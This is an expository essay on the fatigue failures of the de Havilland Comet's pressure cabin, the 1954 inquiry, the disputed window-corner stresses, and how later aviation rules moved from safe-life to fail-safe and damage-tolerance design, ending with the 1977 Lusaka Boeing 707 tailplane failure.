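The cabin failed at most eleven weeks after the decision to test it, because it had split before the RAE redirected the sea search on 6 July. The Comets had been out of service for about ten weeks after the Elba crash. If someone had suspected the cabin in January, a similar test might have exposed its weakness in about the same time, but only if the RAE had given the work the priority it received after the second disaster.

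Before this result, nobody at the RAE had measured the stress around the windows, partly because the stress might be high in many places and each needed its own gauges. After de Havilland had repaired the cabin, the engineers fitted strain gauges and used them to estimate a stress of 43,000 lb per square inch at the edge of a window.

### Reading the wreckage

The tank test showed that a Comet's cabin could fail early, but investigators still had to establish that G-ALYP's had done so. The navy had fitted out salvage ships at Malta in under a fortnight and was searching off Elba by 25 January, at depths of 70 to 100 fathoms (420 to 600 feet). It used underwater television, which no one had used for such a search before. By the end of August it had recovered about 70 per cent of the aircraft by weight.

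Paint marks showed the order in which the parts broke. Pieces of the cabin had flown outwards and struck the wings, leaving blue paint and scratches. On both wings the marks ran straight across the lines where the outer sections later tore off, so the wings must have been whole when the cabin burst. The position of the wing breaks also ruled out the weak area near the wheel wells as the cause, since it was some distance away. After the cabin burst, the tail section, the nose and the outer wings quickly fell away, and the remaining centre of the wing caught fire.

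All four engines had cracked at the hub where the turbine disc joins its shaft, and one disc had broken off completely. De Havilland's engineers suspected that the wing had flipped nose-down while the engines were still running. A spinning disc resists such a turn, as a gyroscope does, and bends its shaft. To check, they hung a running engine in a frame like a pendulum and let it swing. When it turned at nearly 180 degrees a second, the hub broke in the same way. This confirmed that the engine damage and the fire had come after the burst, so fire, the Abell Committee's preferred explanation, had not caused the crash.

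The RAE then tested the break-up sequence with one thirty-sixth scale models made of light wood and designed to break at the suspected places. The staff released them from a kite balloon at a scaled-down height and photographed the fall. The pieces fell as the damage to the wreckage recovered from the sea had suggested. Metallurgists estimated from the burnt metal that the fire had lasted about three minutes, about as long as the wing would have taken to fall from 30,000 feet.

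One important part was still missing. The RAE reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some large pieces clear, and that these would lie back along the flight path towards Rome. The water there was too deep for the earlier methods, so the searchers began trawling in July. On 12 August an Italian fishing boat brought up a panel from the top of the cabin, above the front of the wing. According to the FAA's account, it was found within hours of the change of plan, but the official diary records a gap of five weeks.

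The panel held two windows for the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation device. Investigators used the edges of the torn metal to work out which way each crack had run, and traced the first fracture to the rear window, from which it had spread forwards and backwards along the roof. Experts found signs of fatigue beside a bolt hole at one corner of this window. Lord Cohen thought the fracture had probably started there, but he was not certain. The alternative was the opposite corner, where a small crack had formed during manufacture.

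Duffey calls the familiar story of "square windows" a simplification, because the fracture on G-ALYP began at an opening for aerials and not at a passenger window. He is right about the location, but the mechanism was the same as in the tank failure. Both breaks started near the corner of a cut-out in the skin, where the stress was concentrated.

### Two witnesses who were not convinced

De Havilland and BOAC accepted the RAE's conclusion. Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer whose experience was mainly with propellers of compressed wood, disagreed. He blamed Redux, the adhesive that held the stringers to the skin. He argued that as the Comet climbed, the skin would cool much faster than the stringers inside it, until it was as much as 60 or 70 degrees Celsius colder, and that the shrinking skin would shear the glue. Even if one climb did not break the joint, repeated flights might wear it out. He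 said he had seen failed glue lines in the wreckage.

In steady cruise, the RAE had measured a difference of only about 10 degrees. Jablonsky objected that this was not a reliable guide to the difference in a climb. Cohen agreed that the objection had some force, but he rejected the theory on other evidence. De Havilland had used Redux widely in earlier aircraft without trouble of this kind, and had cycled test joints between 60 and minus 50 degrees without appreciable loss of strength. G-ALYU had been in service for 3,521 hours, and its joints were sound before and after the tank test. The rear fuselage of G-ALYP had hit the sea open end first, and the impact, which had the effect of an explosion inside it, would have torn the joints apart whatever their condition.

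Walter Tye, chief technical officer of the Air Registration Board, accepted that the cabin had burst but doubted that fatigue was the cause. If G-ALYU's life of roughly 3,000 flights was about average, he thought it improbable that two other aircraft would both fail at around 1,000.

Walker answered that the three lives fell well within the scatter expected at high stress. According to *Comet Inquiry* (1954), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, the board's lawyer then asked whether he would have deduced from the tank test alone that a cabin would probably fail at 2,700 hours, the age of the Naples aircraft. Walker replied that the RAE would probably not have agreed to the aircraft continuing to fly, which addressed safety rather than likelihood. Asked for the maximum safe life of a Comet fuselage, he said, "I shouldn't have thought it was worth flying at all." Scatter makes two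 early failures credible but not likely. The later test of G-ALYR, which lasted about twice as long under pressure alone, makes Tye's puzzle a little harder to resolve.

Tye could not name another cause, and he found no evidence of excessive cabin pressure or abnormal external loads. He told the court that if it was completely confident that it had eliminated everything else, fatigue would become the most probable cause. Cohen adopted that reasoning. It is not very secure on its own, because the Abell Committee had also gone through every cause it could think of. The fatigue marks at the bolt hole and the paint on the wings gave the court's finding on Elba firmer support, because they were positive evidence from the aircraft itself.

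### What the court could say about Naples

Investigators had no such evidence for G-ALYY because its wreckage lay under more than 3,000 feet of water, too deep to salvage. Searchers recovered only bodies, seats and other floating debris. Asked for the cause, Cohen wrote that he could give no definite answer, but that it was "at least possible" that the cause was the same as at Elba. The minister repeated those words to the Commons on 16 February, according to Hansard (1955), the record of Parliament. The FAA's summary that the cause was most likely the same is stronger than the court's finding.

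In comparing the Elba and Naples accidents, Cohen relied on the similar weather, height and time since take-off, and on the condition of the bodies. By his own figures, the heights and times match only loosely, at 27,000 feet against nearly 35,000 and 20 minutes against 38. The flights were more alike in their stage of the climb, when the pressure on the cabin was high. The RAE had also found that the Comet's wing had a low resistance to fatigue, and that fuel from the tank vents could reach the area near the jet pipes. Investigators could exclude both as causes at Elba from the wreckage, but they could not exclude either at Naples, though the RAE thought wing fatigue unlikely there.

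Before G-ALYY left Rome, mechanics tracing a fuel gauge fault found loose bolts inside the left wing and an inspection panel half secured. Someone had refitted the panel badly in London a few days earlier. The mechanics replaced and tightened the bolts, and Cohen was satisfied that the lapse had not contributed to the crash. Cabin fatigue is still the best explanation for Naples, because G-ALYY had a cabin of the same design and had made enough flights to be at risk, but the case for it rests on evidence from the other two aircraft.

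### The ruling that nobody was to blame

Cohen found that no one's wrongful act, default or negligence had caused the Elba accident, and that he had no evidence to blame anyone for the Naples accident. He judged de Havilland by the good engineering practice of its day, and it did well because it had exceeded the rules and the regulator shared its trust in static tests. No party at the inquiry alleged that anyone had knowingly taken an unnecessary risk.

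Under a standard based on common practice, however, nobody is negligent if the whole industry makes the same mistake. Parts of the court's own report could support a harsher view. The assessors described the principles of designing against fatigue as long established, and Cohen recommended wider use of existing methods for calculating stress in a pressure cabin.

The treatment of cracks is another weak point. Workers building G-ALYP had found small cracks in the reinforcing plates around the aerial windows, and de Havilland had approved the usual remedy of drilling a tiny hole at each end to stop them spreading. Cohen held that this would have been proper if the stress had been as low as the company believed, and he blamed the company for neither the belief nor the drilling. Another crack, in the skin at a corner of the rear aerial window, had also been drilled, but there was no paperwork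 for it, and it had grown past one of its holes during the aircraft's life. The final fracture did not pass through this crack, so the missing paperwork was a failure of procedure with no proven consequence.

The decision to resume flights is easier to criticise than the design. Cohen defended it partly on the ground that only one Comet accident was unexplained at the time. This assumes that the Calcutta crash had been fully explained, but the Air Safety Board had told the minister that the two crashes might share a cause. The board could have recommended a height limit, which would have reduced the pressure load on every flight, but it had no particular reason to choose that restriction while nobody suspected the cabin. Cohen's ruling is fair to the individuals, who acted openly and on the advice they had. It is less convincing as a defence of the arrangement, because the people who had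 designed, bought and certified the Comet also advised on whether it was safe to fly again.

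## Why de Havilland's tests passed a cabin that failed in service

Lord Cohen excused de Havilland for trusting its 1953 test, but his court still had to explain why a section of Comet cabin had lasted 18,000 pressure cycles in that test at the company's works, when G-ALYU, a complete aircraft of the same design, failed in the RAE's tank after about 3,060. The assessors found part of the explanation while settling a dispute about the stress at the window corners.

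### The disputed stress

The RAE estimated the stress at the edge of a window on G-ALYU at 43,000 lb per square inch at working pressure. Other known loads raised the estimate to 45,700, about 70 per cent of the metal's ultimate strength. Withey attributes about 650 of the increase to ordinary flight loads and 1,950 to gusts, so cabin pressure caused nearly all of the stress.

De Havilland thought the estimate unreliable, partly because the RAE had extrapolated from the gauges to the edge. Atkinson and colleagues' highest gauge reading on G-ALYR was 40,800, and they estimated 47,700 at the edge, so extrapolation added about 17 per cent. If the RAE's figure for G-ALYU included the same proportional increase, the gauge reading behind it would have been about 37,000, still well above the company's average of 28,000 for the area.

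The company's other objection was stronger. If the stress was 43,000 at P, it should have been 86,000 at 2 P, about 30 per cent more than the metal could bear. Yet de Havilland had taken its own test section to 2 P without breaking it, so the company concluded that the stress at P must be lower than the RAE believed.

That argument works only if stress rises in proportion to pressure until the metal breaks, which the 2 P rule also assumed. The assessors answered that the alloy is ductile, meaning it stretches permanently before it breaks, and that this stretching relieves the stress where it is highest. Hall also supported the RAE's figure by using existing theoretical solutions to calculate the stress round an opening of this shape in a thin pressurised cylinder. The window frame and the stiffeners made his result inexact, but it agreed reasonably well with the gauge readings. The assessors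 concluded that the stress at the edge was probably over 40,000. They wrote that no substantial disagreement remained between the company and the RAE by the end of the hearings.

### How an overload lengthens fatigue life

Metal under low stress is elastic, so it returns to its original size when the load is removed. Above its yield stress, it stays partly stretched. Atkinson and colleagues give the specification for the Comet's skin alloy, D.T.D. 546B. The alloy had to withstand at least 20 long tons (44,800 lb) per square inch before it kept a stretch of 0.1 per cent, and at least 26 long tons (about 58,200 lb) per square inch before it broke. The inquiry's figure for the ultimate strength, about 65,000 lb per square inch, is higher because the specification gives only the minimum.

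The inquiry explained the effect of the overload only in words, but these figures allow a rough calculation. The calculation assumes that the metal at the window edge behaves elastically up to 44,800 and then stretches with no further rise in stress.

When the pressure first rises, the edge reaches its yield stress at about 1.04 P. From there to 2 P it stretches permanently. The still-elastic skin around it takes the extra load, so the edge never reaches 86,000 and doesn't break.

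When the pressure comes off, the surrounding skin springs back to its original size and squeezes the metal at the edge, which is now slightly too long to fit. Unloading is elastic, so the stress at the edge falls by the full 86,000, from 44,800 to minus 41,200 (compression). The next time the cabin reaches P, the stress rises by 43,000, to only 1,800.

| Highest pressure the cabin has had | Stress at the edge with no pressure | Stress at the edge at P | Swing in each cycle | Average |
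|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 43,000 | 43,000 | 21,500 |
| 1⅓ P | −12,500 | 30,500 | 43,000 | 9,000 |
| 2 P | −41,200 | 1,800 | 43,000 | −19,700 |

All figures are in lb per square inch. The stress swing is the same in every row because each flight adds and removes the same pressure, but the average stress falls. A fatigue crack grows when a load pulls its faces apart, and grows much more slowly, if at all, when the surrounding metal holds them shut. After an overload to 2 P, the edge spends nearly the whole cycle in compression.

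The row for 1⅓ P applies to the airliners. Both lost Comets had passed proof tests at that pressure, which was also the highest G-ALYU had undergone. By this calculation, the proof tests gave the airliners a little of the same protection, but the metal at the edge was still in considerable tension on every flight.

Real metal hardens as it stretches, so the true compression would be smaller than the table shows. The cracks also began at rivet holes, not at the edge. If a hole raised the stress at P to roughly 60,000, as Atkinson and colleagues' figures imply, the metal beside it would yield even on an ordinary flight. The same method, allowing the metal to yield in compression too, gives an average stress beside the hole of about 14,800 in tension for a cabin that has only been pressurised to P, and about 14,800 in compression for one that has been to 2P. The exact values are uncertain, but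 the direction of the effect is the same at the hole and at the edge.

The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's report records that de Havilland loaded the test section to 2 P twice before starting the fatigue cycles. The assessors thought this was "at any rate a partial explanation" of the section's long life, but conceded that nobody could prove it directly. Engineers already knew in general that a high initial load could make parts more resistant to fatigue, and had sometimes used one for that purpose. Some had proposed doing the same to pressure cabins, which the assessors thought difficult and possibly dangerous.

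The FAA's account, which Aerossurance quotes, says instead that the overload cold-worked the metal at the corners, which changed its properties. Withey suggests that it probably deformed any small cracks already present and made them less harmful. Both changes may have occurred, but the assessors' explanation doesn't depend on either, since the compression alone would have slowed a crack.

Cohen thought it was reasonable at the time for Harper to trust the margin to cover this effect. But the reasoning was weak because nobody had estimated how much life the overload had added. De Havilland could have avoided the question by building a new section and cycling it before applying any overload.

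### Other differences between the test section and an airliner

De Havilland had closed the open end of the front section with a stiff bulkhead, rather near the windows that most interested the inquiry. The assessors thought the stress around those windows might therefore have differed appreciably from the stress in a complete cabin. A rigid wall stops the skin beside it from expanding, which would usually lower the hoop stress, but the assessors would not say whether the bulkhead had made the section stronger or weaker. The section also had fewer windows than a real cabin.

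The front section that de Havilland tested stopped just short of the wing, so it may also have left out the weakest part of the cabin. When Atkinson and colleagues tested G-ALYR, cracks appeared earliest above the wing, and all six windows there had cracked by 8,941 cycles. They gave three possible reasons. The average stress at the window corners was about 20 per cent higher than at the corners of the escape hatches, the cabin there was not a complete cylinder because the floor had to resist the pressure, and flying and landing loads in service had been highest in that area.

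Like de Havilland, the RAE loaded G-ALYR's cabin by pressure alone. The cabin's port forward escape hatch, in the part that de Havilland's front section reproduced, did not fail until 11,246 cycles. De Havilland's section lasted nearly six times as long as G-ALYU, but only 1.6 times as long as the matching part of G-ALYR. This suggests that the absence of wing loads and the choice of which part to test explain more of the section's long life than a simple comparison with G-ALYU would imply. With only one specimen of each kind, nobody can work out exactly how much each cause contributed.

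De Havilland had also built a centre section. According to Withey's lecture, it went through 16,000 cycles at P, but the court's report describes the 1953 fatigue test only on the front section. If the company did cycle the centre section, it had first pressurised it to 2P, as it had the front section.

### What an allowance for scatter would have achieved

A single test can't show whether the specimen is typical, unusually strong or unusually weak. The assessors expected the longest life at high stress to be at least nine times the shortest. The inquiry did not apply this ratio to the 1953 result, but the arithmetic is short. If de Havilland's section happened to be the strongest cabin of its kind, the weakest would last

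18,000 ÷ 9 = 2,000 flights

Allowing for scatter alone would not have saved either aircraft. A safe life of 2,000 flights would have left both in service when they failed, G-ALYP at 1,290 flights and G-ALYY at 900. To retire them in time, de Havilland would have had to divide its test result by 14 for G-ALYP and by 20 for G-ALYY.

Accounting for service loads narrows the gap a little. Walker's allowance for loads that the tank left out would lower the limit from 2,000 to about 1,630. If service loads halved the life, as the comparison of G-ALYR with G-ALYU suggests they might, the limit would be 1,000. A limit of 1,000 would have retired G-ALYP before it failed, but not G-ALYY.

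Even so, the calculation would have been useful in 1953. A possible life of 2,000 flights, against a target of 10,000, would have been a reason to test a second section or examine the stress more closely. On a more favourable reading, De Havilland's section was average, and the weakest cabin fell short of it by the same factor as the strongest exceeded it. The weakest would then last about a third as long, or 6,000 flights, which is still well below the target. The company could see an ample margin only by treating 18,000 flights as roughly the life of every Comet.

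### Could inspectors have found the cracks?

The RAE kept testing Comet cabins after the inquiry. By June 1960 Atkinson and colleagues had taken G-ALYR to 11,319 cycles and found cracks at sixteen corners of nine windows and two escape hatches. They watched nine of the cracks through an inverted periscope from the time they first saw them, and repaired most of the openings before the cabin could burst.

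A typical crack was a quarter of an inch long when it was first seen and then grew by about an inch in 500 cycles. At about 4.5 inches it met a frame, one of the hoops that ran round the inside of the cabin every 21 inches. A frame bolted only to the stringers did nothing to stop it. Where the frame was also riveted to the skin, the crack slowed down and sometimes stopped for a while at a rivet hole, once for more than 1,800 cycles. About two inches beyond the frame, at a total length of around 6.5 inches, the crack was long enough to spread suddenly.

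Several cracks in the section above the wing became critical much sooner, at about 3 inches, and one grew 2 inches in a single cycle. At the port forward escape hatch, the cabin failed when the crack was only 2.75 inches long. An inspector would therefore have had to find cracks well under 3 inches long.

A crack reached a quarter of an inch only after about 90 per cent of the cabin's life had passed. If the same proportion held for G-ALYP, its crack would have been at least that long for about its last 130 flights, or roughly 370 flying hours at an average of 2.9 hours a flight. Each maintenance certificate lasted 75 hours, so mechanics would have carried out about five routine inspections in that period. They might have found the crack, but Atkinson and colleagues thought that reliable detection would need special procedures, and suggested partly pressurising the cabin to open the cracks.

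Even inspection might have missed the crack that destroyed G-ALYP. According to Withey, it grew in the skin beneath a reinforcing plate, where nobody could see it.

### Notches, bending and a knife edge

Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, report a 1987 analysis by Swift that drew attention to details the inquiry had not stressed, including bending. The skin near an opening bends out of its own plane as well as stretching, so one face of the sheet carries more stress than the other. Swift pointed out that the inner face would have had significantly higher stress than the outer face, where the RAE had attached its gauges, so the RAE's disputed stress figure of 43,000 may have been too low. The Comet's designers would not have calculated this bending, and neither did the designers of later jets, but a test on a complete cabin includes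 it automatically.

Swift also examined the frames. De Havilland had cut notches in them for the stringers to pass through, which broke the outer edge of each frame at every notch. The load this edge would have carried passed into the skin and produced a very high stress at the nearest fastener. In G-ALYP that fastener was a bolt with a conical head set in a matching recess. The recess thinned the skin and the plate over it to a knife edge around the hole, where the crack probably began.

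Later designers bridged such gaps with crack-stopper straps, bands of metal that lie across the path of a growing crack and take load from the torn skin. Swift calculated that the Comet's basic shell could have survived a crack up to two frame spacings long, about 42 inches, if it ran midway between the lines of notches, and anyone could have seen a crack of that size. But along a line of notches, the shell could not safely carry a crack even one spacing long. An engineer who tested a crack in the stronger position would have greatly overestimated how well the cabin tolerated cracks.

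### Calculating the life of G-ALYP

In 1963 Paris and Erdogan published a rule for how fast a fatigue crack grows, which engineers now call the Paris law. It says that

growth per cycle = A × (S × √(πa))^m

where S is the swing in stress, a is the length of the crack, and A and m are constants that engineers measure for each metal. A longer crack grows faster, so most of its life passes while it is still short.

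Nobody had measured the constants for the Comet's alloy, which manufacturers had stopped using. Withey obtained them from the RAE's records of cracks in G-ALYU and G-ALYR, and found that m was about 5. An electron microscope image of a replica of the broken edge from G-ALYP showed a starting crack about 1.5 mm long beside the bolt hole. He used a stress of 128 megapascals (about 18,600 lb per square inch), calculated from the hoop formula, and a final crack length of 165 mm (about 6.5 inches). He calculated that the crack would have taken 1,272 flights to grow from the first length to the last, and the aircraft had made 1,290.

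The agreement is impressive, but it depends heavily on the starting values. The first row of the table is his result, and the other rows show what his equation gives when one of those values changes.

| Starting crack | Stress swing (lb per square inch) | Calculated life in flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 18,600 | 1,272 |
| 1.0 mm | 18,600 | about 2,340 |
| 1.9 mm | 18,600 | about 890 |
| 0.1 mm | 18,600 | about 74,000 |
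| 1.5 mm | 10,000 | about 28,000 |

The last row uses the general stress that the RAE measured in the skin. Withey had reason to choose a higher value, because the bolt hole was about 90 mm from the window and the stress increased as the crack grew towards the window. But a single constant value can only approximate that increasing stress, so a match to within 18 flights must be partly luck.

The row for 0.1 mm matters because Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the de-Havilland Comet-I*, had earlier estimated a starting defect of about that size, which he thought compatible with the manufacturing methods of the time. The two estimates differ by a factor of fifteen, so the earlier one must have assumed a higher stress or a different growth rate. The microscope evidence makes the larger crack more credible.

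According to the equation, lengthening the starting crack by less than a millimetre shortens the cabin's life from 2,340 flights to 890, which roughly covers the range from G-ALYU to G-ALYY. Small manufacturing flaws could therefore have caused much of the scatter that puzzled Walter Tye at the inquiry. Withey blames de Havilland's practice of punching rivets through the skin instead of drilling the holes first, which left small cracks around the rivets.

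The Paris law also gives a rough idea of how the section would have performed in a tougher test. According to Withey, the Air Registration Board proposed a test of 15,000 cycles at 1¼ P in June 1953. With m equal to 5, raising the stress by a quarter makes a crack grow about three times as fast (1.25 to the fifth power is 3.05). A section that lasted 18,000 cycles at P would then have lasted about 5,900. The estimate is crude, because the time before a crack appears may depend on stress differently, but it suggests that the section would have failed the proposed test even with the benefit of its earlier overload.

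### The story of the square windows

The inquiry traced failures on two complete aircraft. G-ALYP broke at an aerial window and G-ALYU at an escape hatch. Neither failure began at a passenger window, although popular accounts often say that the Comets crashed because their passenger windows were square.

Aerossurance calls the story a misconception and suggests that the oval windows of later Comets encouraged it. That correction can go too far, because the passenger windows were a weakness. On G-ALYR they cracked first, and on G-ALYU cracks had formed at several of them by the time the escape hatch gave way. The shape of an opening also affected the stress. The escape hatches had a corner radius of 4 inches, compared with 3 inches for the windows, which probably helps to explain why the stress at the hatch corners was lower.

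The shape of the windows was only part of the trouble. Even a perfectly round hole in a pressurised tube raises the hoop stress at its edge to two and a half times the general level, by a standard result in elasticity theory. The calculated hoop stress in the skin along the Comet's windows was about 14,100 psi, so the stress at the edge of an unreinforced round hole would have been about 35,000 psi, compared with the RAE's estimate of 43,000 psi. A rounder window would also have needed reinforcement, and the rivets holding the reinforcement would have added stress concentrations of their own.

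The aerial windows on G-ALYR are further evidence that shape alone does not explain the failures. Atkinson and colleagues estimated a stress of only 33,000 to 34,400 at the corners of the rear window, though they had to fix their gauges to the reinforcing plate over the skin. After 11,319 cycles they removed the plates and found no fatigue cracks in the skin. On G-ALYP the same kind of opening had failed after 1,290 flights. The flaw beside G-ALYP's bolt hole and the loads of real flight probably explain the difference.

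Withey goes further and argues that cracks at the window rivets were easy to spot and allowed a cabin life of more than 5,000 cycles. This is true of G-ALYR, but G-ALYU failed from a rivet hole at the corner of its escape hatch after about 3,060 cycles. Manufacturing flaws made some cabins fail much earlier than others, but even a cabin without an unusual flaw would have failed long before 10,000 flights in service.

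Rounding the windows did not prevent fatigue cracks either. The University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft* has photographs of a later model with rounded windows, in which repeated pressurisation started cracks at the rivet holes. De Havilland told the inquiry that it would redesign the windows and also thicken the skin to lower the stress throughout the cabin. The Comet 4 entered airline service in 1958 with a new window design that, according to Withey, needed less riveting and so left fewer small cracks in the skin.

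## 1955 to today: how aircraft rules on fatigue changed after each accident

Most of the Comet inquiry's recommendations were for research. According to the FAA, it called for more work on how aluminium alloys stretch, how stress spreads through the skin of a fuselage, and what happens when pressure takes the metal past its yield stress. It also recommended wider use of strain gauges. On 1 July 1956, Britain revised its requirements for pressure cabins. Makers now had to run a repeated loading test on a complete cabin that had never been through a strength test, so a company that also wanted to test a whole cabin for strength would need to build two.

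By the time the Comet 4 entered service in 1958, the Boeing 707, the French Caravelle and the Soviet Tu-104 were all flying, and the makers of the new jets had started to design against fatigue differently.

### From a safe life to a second path for the load

De Havilland had designed the Comet for a safe life. Engineers using this method estimate how many flights a part will last, reduce the figure to allow for variation between parts, and retire the part at that number, assuming that no serious crack will appear earlier. Wanhill and colleagues write that the Comet showed that cracks could appear much sooner than the analysis predicted, and that makers could guarantee safety this way only by giving major components uneconomically short lives. The lives would be short because, by the inquiry's figure, the strongest cabin may last nine times as long as the weakest. A maker who wants 10,000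 flights from every cabin might therefore need to see a test cabin survive 90,000.

By 1955 researchers at the Aeronautical Research Laboratories in Melbourne had tested more than 170 wings from surplus Mustang fighters, which gave designers a large body of data. But they also found that the place where a wing usually failed changed with the size of the load, so a test at the wrong load could lead designers to focus on the wrong part.

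In the late 1950s airliner makers adopted fail-safe design. A fail-safe structure gives the load more than one path, so that when one member breaks, the others hold until someone notices the damage. This appealed to designers after the Comet because they no longer had to predict when a crack would start.

The American rule, section 4b.270 of the Civil Air Regulations, let makers choose between a safe life and fail-safe strength. According to *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78* (Wilkinson, 1979), makers who chose the second option had to show "by analysis and/or tests" that a catastrophe was not probable after one principal part of the structure had failed from fatigue or had obviously partly failed. British rules were equally flexible. An appendix to the American rule advised but did not require makers to plan inspections that would find fatigue damage. When Britain accepted the 707 in 1960,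 it also required Boeing to submit an inspection programme for cracks.

A few years after Britain began requiring a fatigue test on every new type of pressure cabin, a maker could still get a wing or tail approved without one.

### The B-47 and the F-111: cracks from the first day

Air forces learned about fatigue separately from civil aviation. The United States Air Force had accepted the B-47, a jet bomber with a thin, flexible wing, on the basis of a static test in 1950 and a later survey of high flight loads. In March and April 1958, three years after Lord Cohen's report on the Comet, four B-47s broke up from fatigue after between 1,129 and 2,419 flying hours. As with the Comet, strength under high loads had been mistaken for resistance to fatigue. The Air Force inspected and reworked more than 1,600 aircraft by January 1959, and from then on required manufacturers to prove a safe life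 by fatigue-testing a full-size airframe for several lifetimes.

On 22 December 1969 an F-111, a swing-wing fighter-bomber, lost its left wing on a low-level training flight. The aircraft had flown 107 hours and was pulling about 3.5 g, less than half the load factor General Dynamics had designed it for. Investigators found a flaw 23.4 mm long and 5.9 mm deep in a high-strength steel plate at the wing pivot. The flaw had formed during manufacture, and inspectors had missed it. Fatigue had extended it only slightly before the plate snapped.

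No fatigue test of a sound airframe, however long, could have predicted the F-111 failure. A fatigue test measures the life of the design, and the result applies to a particular aircraft only if it was built as well as the test specimen. The Air Force immediately responded by loading every F-111 at minus 40 degrees Celsius. Steel is more brittle in the cold, so a large crack would make the part break during the test. An aircraft that passed could have only small cracks, and engineers could calculate how long these would take to become dangerous. The Comets' proof tests had not given engineers a basis for this calculation.

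The F-111 might have remained an isolated case, but the Air Force was also finding early, widespread cracks in the wings of its C-5A transports. The U.S. Air Force's *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Fail-Safety Life Limits* (2011) dates the Air Force's change of method to July 1974, when it issued specification MIL-A-83444. The specification required designers to assume that every new structure already has cracks. Under this approach, called damage tolerance, they could rely on alternative load paths or on slow crack growth. The Air Force concentrated on slow growth because many parts of a combat aircraft have only one load path.

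### A damage tolerance calculation, step by step

The calculation needs a starting crack, a law for how it grows and the length at which the structure fails. The Comet's cabin skin is a convenient example because Withey worked out how fast its cracks grew.

For structures that rely on slow crack growth, the 1974 specification requires designers to assume a starting crack 1.27 mm long at a fastener hole, even if a high-quality factory inspection has found nothing.

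For the growth, take the Paris law with Withey's exponent of 5. Adding up the growth from a starting length a to a critical length c, both in millimetres, gives

flights = K × (1 ÷ a^1.5 − 1 ÷ c^1.5)

where K combines the properties of the metal with the stress. Withey's result for G-ALYP, 1,272 flights for growth from 1.5 mm to 165 mm at 18,600 lb per square inch, makes K about 2,340.

The critical length is the longest crack the structure can have and still carry the load the rules require. This example uses the same 165 mm. The exact figure has little effect on the calculated life, because a crack grows so quickly near the end. A critical length of 75 mm would shorten that life by less than one per cent.

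A crack of 1.27 mm therefore takes about 1,630 flights to become critical. If nobody can inspect the part, the specification requires this growth to last two design lifetimes, so the cabin would be limited to about 815 flights. Both G-ALYY and G-ALYP would have reached that limit before they broke up.

If mechanics can inspect the part, the crack-growth calculation restarts at each inspection, beginning with the longest crack they might have missed. The specification sets this at 6.35 mm beyond the edge of the fastener head. Even if the whole crack were only 6.35 mm long, it would become critical after about 145 more flights. The structure must survive two inspection periods, so that mechanics have a second chance to find a crack they missed. They would therefore have to inspect the part every 72 flights.

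No airline would accept such an interval, so the designer lowers the stress. Because crack growth depends on the fifth power of stress, a modest reduction slows it greatly.

| Stress in the skin (lb per square inch) | Limit without inspection (flights) | Interval between inspections (flights) |
|---|---|---|
| 18,600 | about 815 | about 72 |
| 13,950 (a quarter less) | about 3,400 | about 305 |
| 9,300 (half) | about 26,000 | about 2,300 |

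To reach de Havilland's target of 10,000 flights without inspection, the stress would have to fall by nearly 40 per cent, to about 11,300.

The example makes the method look better than it would have in 1953, because it uses a growth rate taken from cracks in Comets and a stress that Withey chose to suit G-ALYP, and a designer then had neither. As in Withey's own calculation, the answer also depends heavily on the starting crack. For estimates of economic life, the Air Force let designers assume a starting flaw of only 0.254 mm, from which the same formula gives about 18,000 flights, eleven times as many. Wanhill and colleagues warn that growth laws measured on long cracks are unreliable for such short ones. They report that in the joints of pressure cabins up to three quarters of the life can pass before a crack begins to grow regularly, while in high-performance aircraft cracks may grow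 almost at once from flaws smaller than 0.1 mm. Assuming a larger starting crack is partly a way to avoid this uncertainty.

Civil authorities never accepted the Air Force's option for parts that cannot be inspected. They treat these parts as safe-life items, which gives manufacturers a reason to avoid using them.

### Lusaka, 1977: a backup that nobody had tested

On 14 May 1977 a Boeing 707 freighter of the British airline Dan-Air was approaching Lusaka in good weather when its right tailplane came off. The aircraft pitched into a vertical dive from about 800 feet, and all six people on board died. Boeing had built the aircraft in 1963, and it had made 16,723 flights in 47,621 hours.

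An airliner's tailplane pushes down to balance the nose, which puts the top edge of its rear spar in tension. On the 707 this spar carried about 95 per cent of the tailplane's load, according to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*. On early 707s the spar had two chords, strips along its top and bottom edges that resist bending. In Boeing's fatigue test of this design, the spar did not crack until 240,000 simulated flights, and when engineers deliberately broke the top attachment under full load, the rest of the tailplane held.

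The 300 series needed a larger tailplane. Boeing added a third chord halfway down the spar as a reserve, with a loosely fitting pin so that it would carry no load, and suffer no fatigue, until the top chord broke. Flight tests then showed that the new tailplane twisted too easily, so Boeing replaced part of its aluminium top skin with stainless steel. The stiffer skin carried more load and passed it into the top chord through the fasteners near the root. Boeing's engineers expected higher fastener loads there, but did not realise how much the change would reduce fatigue strength. The rules did not require a fatigue test of the new tailplane, and Boeing did not do one.

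The fatal crack began at the eleventh fastener hole from the root. Nearer the root, the loads were high enough to bend the fasteners and stretch their holes, which relieved the stress in the metal. Wilkinson concluded that the load at the eleventh hole was just too low to do this, but high enough to start a crack. The crack began to grow after about 9,400 flights and took about 7,200 more to cut through the chord, growing about one millimetre every 125 flights for much of its length. It grew this fast partly because the raised speedbrakes shook the tailplane about five times a second during the landing roll, with loads of up to 80 per cent of the flight's maximum. The fatigue analysis had not included these loads.

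The centre chord, which was the reserve, should then have carried the load. Boeing had calculated its strength on the assumption that a broken top chord would carry nothing. But the stub of the top chord between the crack and the fuselage was very stiff and still took about 30 per cent of the bending load. That load passed from the outer part of the top chord down into the centre chord, then back up into the stub. This pulled the centre chord's top flange across the grain of the metal, the direction in which it was weakest, until the flange tore away and the crack turned down through the chord. When Boeing cut the top chord of another tailplane and loaded the tailplane on a rig, the spar failed in a very similar way. It failed at about 35 per cent more than the steady load of a normal approach, which pulling the nose up could exceed.

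Wilkinson concluded from this that a structure with one spare load path is fail-safe only while its main member is whole. Once that member breaks, the spare lasts only a limited time, and someone has to find the break before the spare fails too. He estimated that the tailplane probably lasted up to 100 flights after the top chord failed. In its formal findings, *AIB Accident Findings* (2022), the Accidents Investigation Branch concluded that the scheduled inspections could not detect a partial crack but would probably have revealed a complete break.

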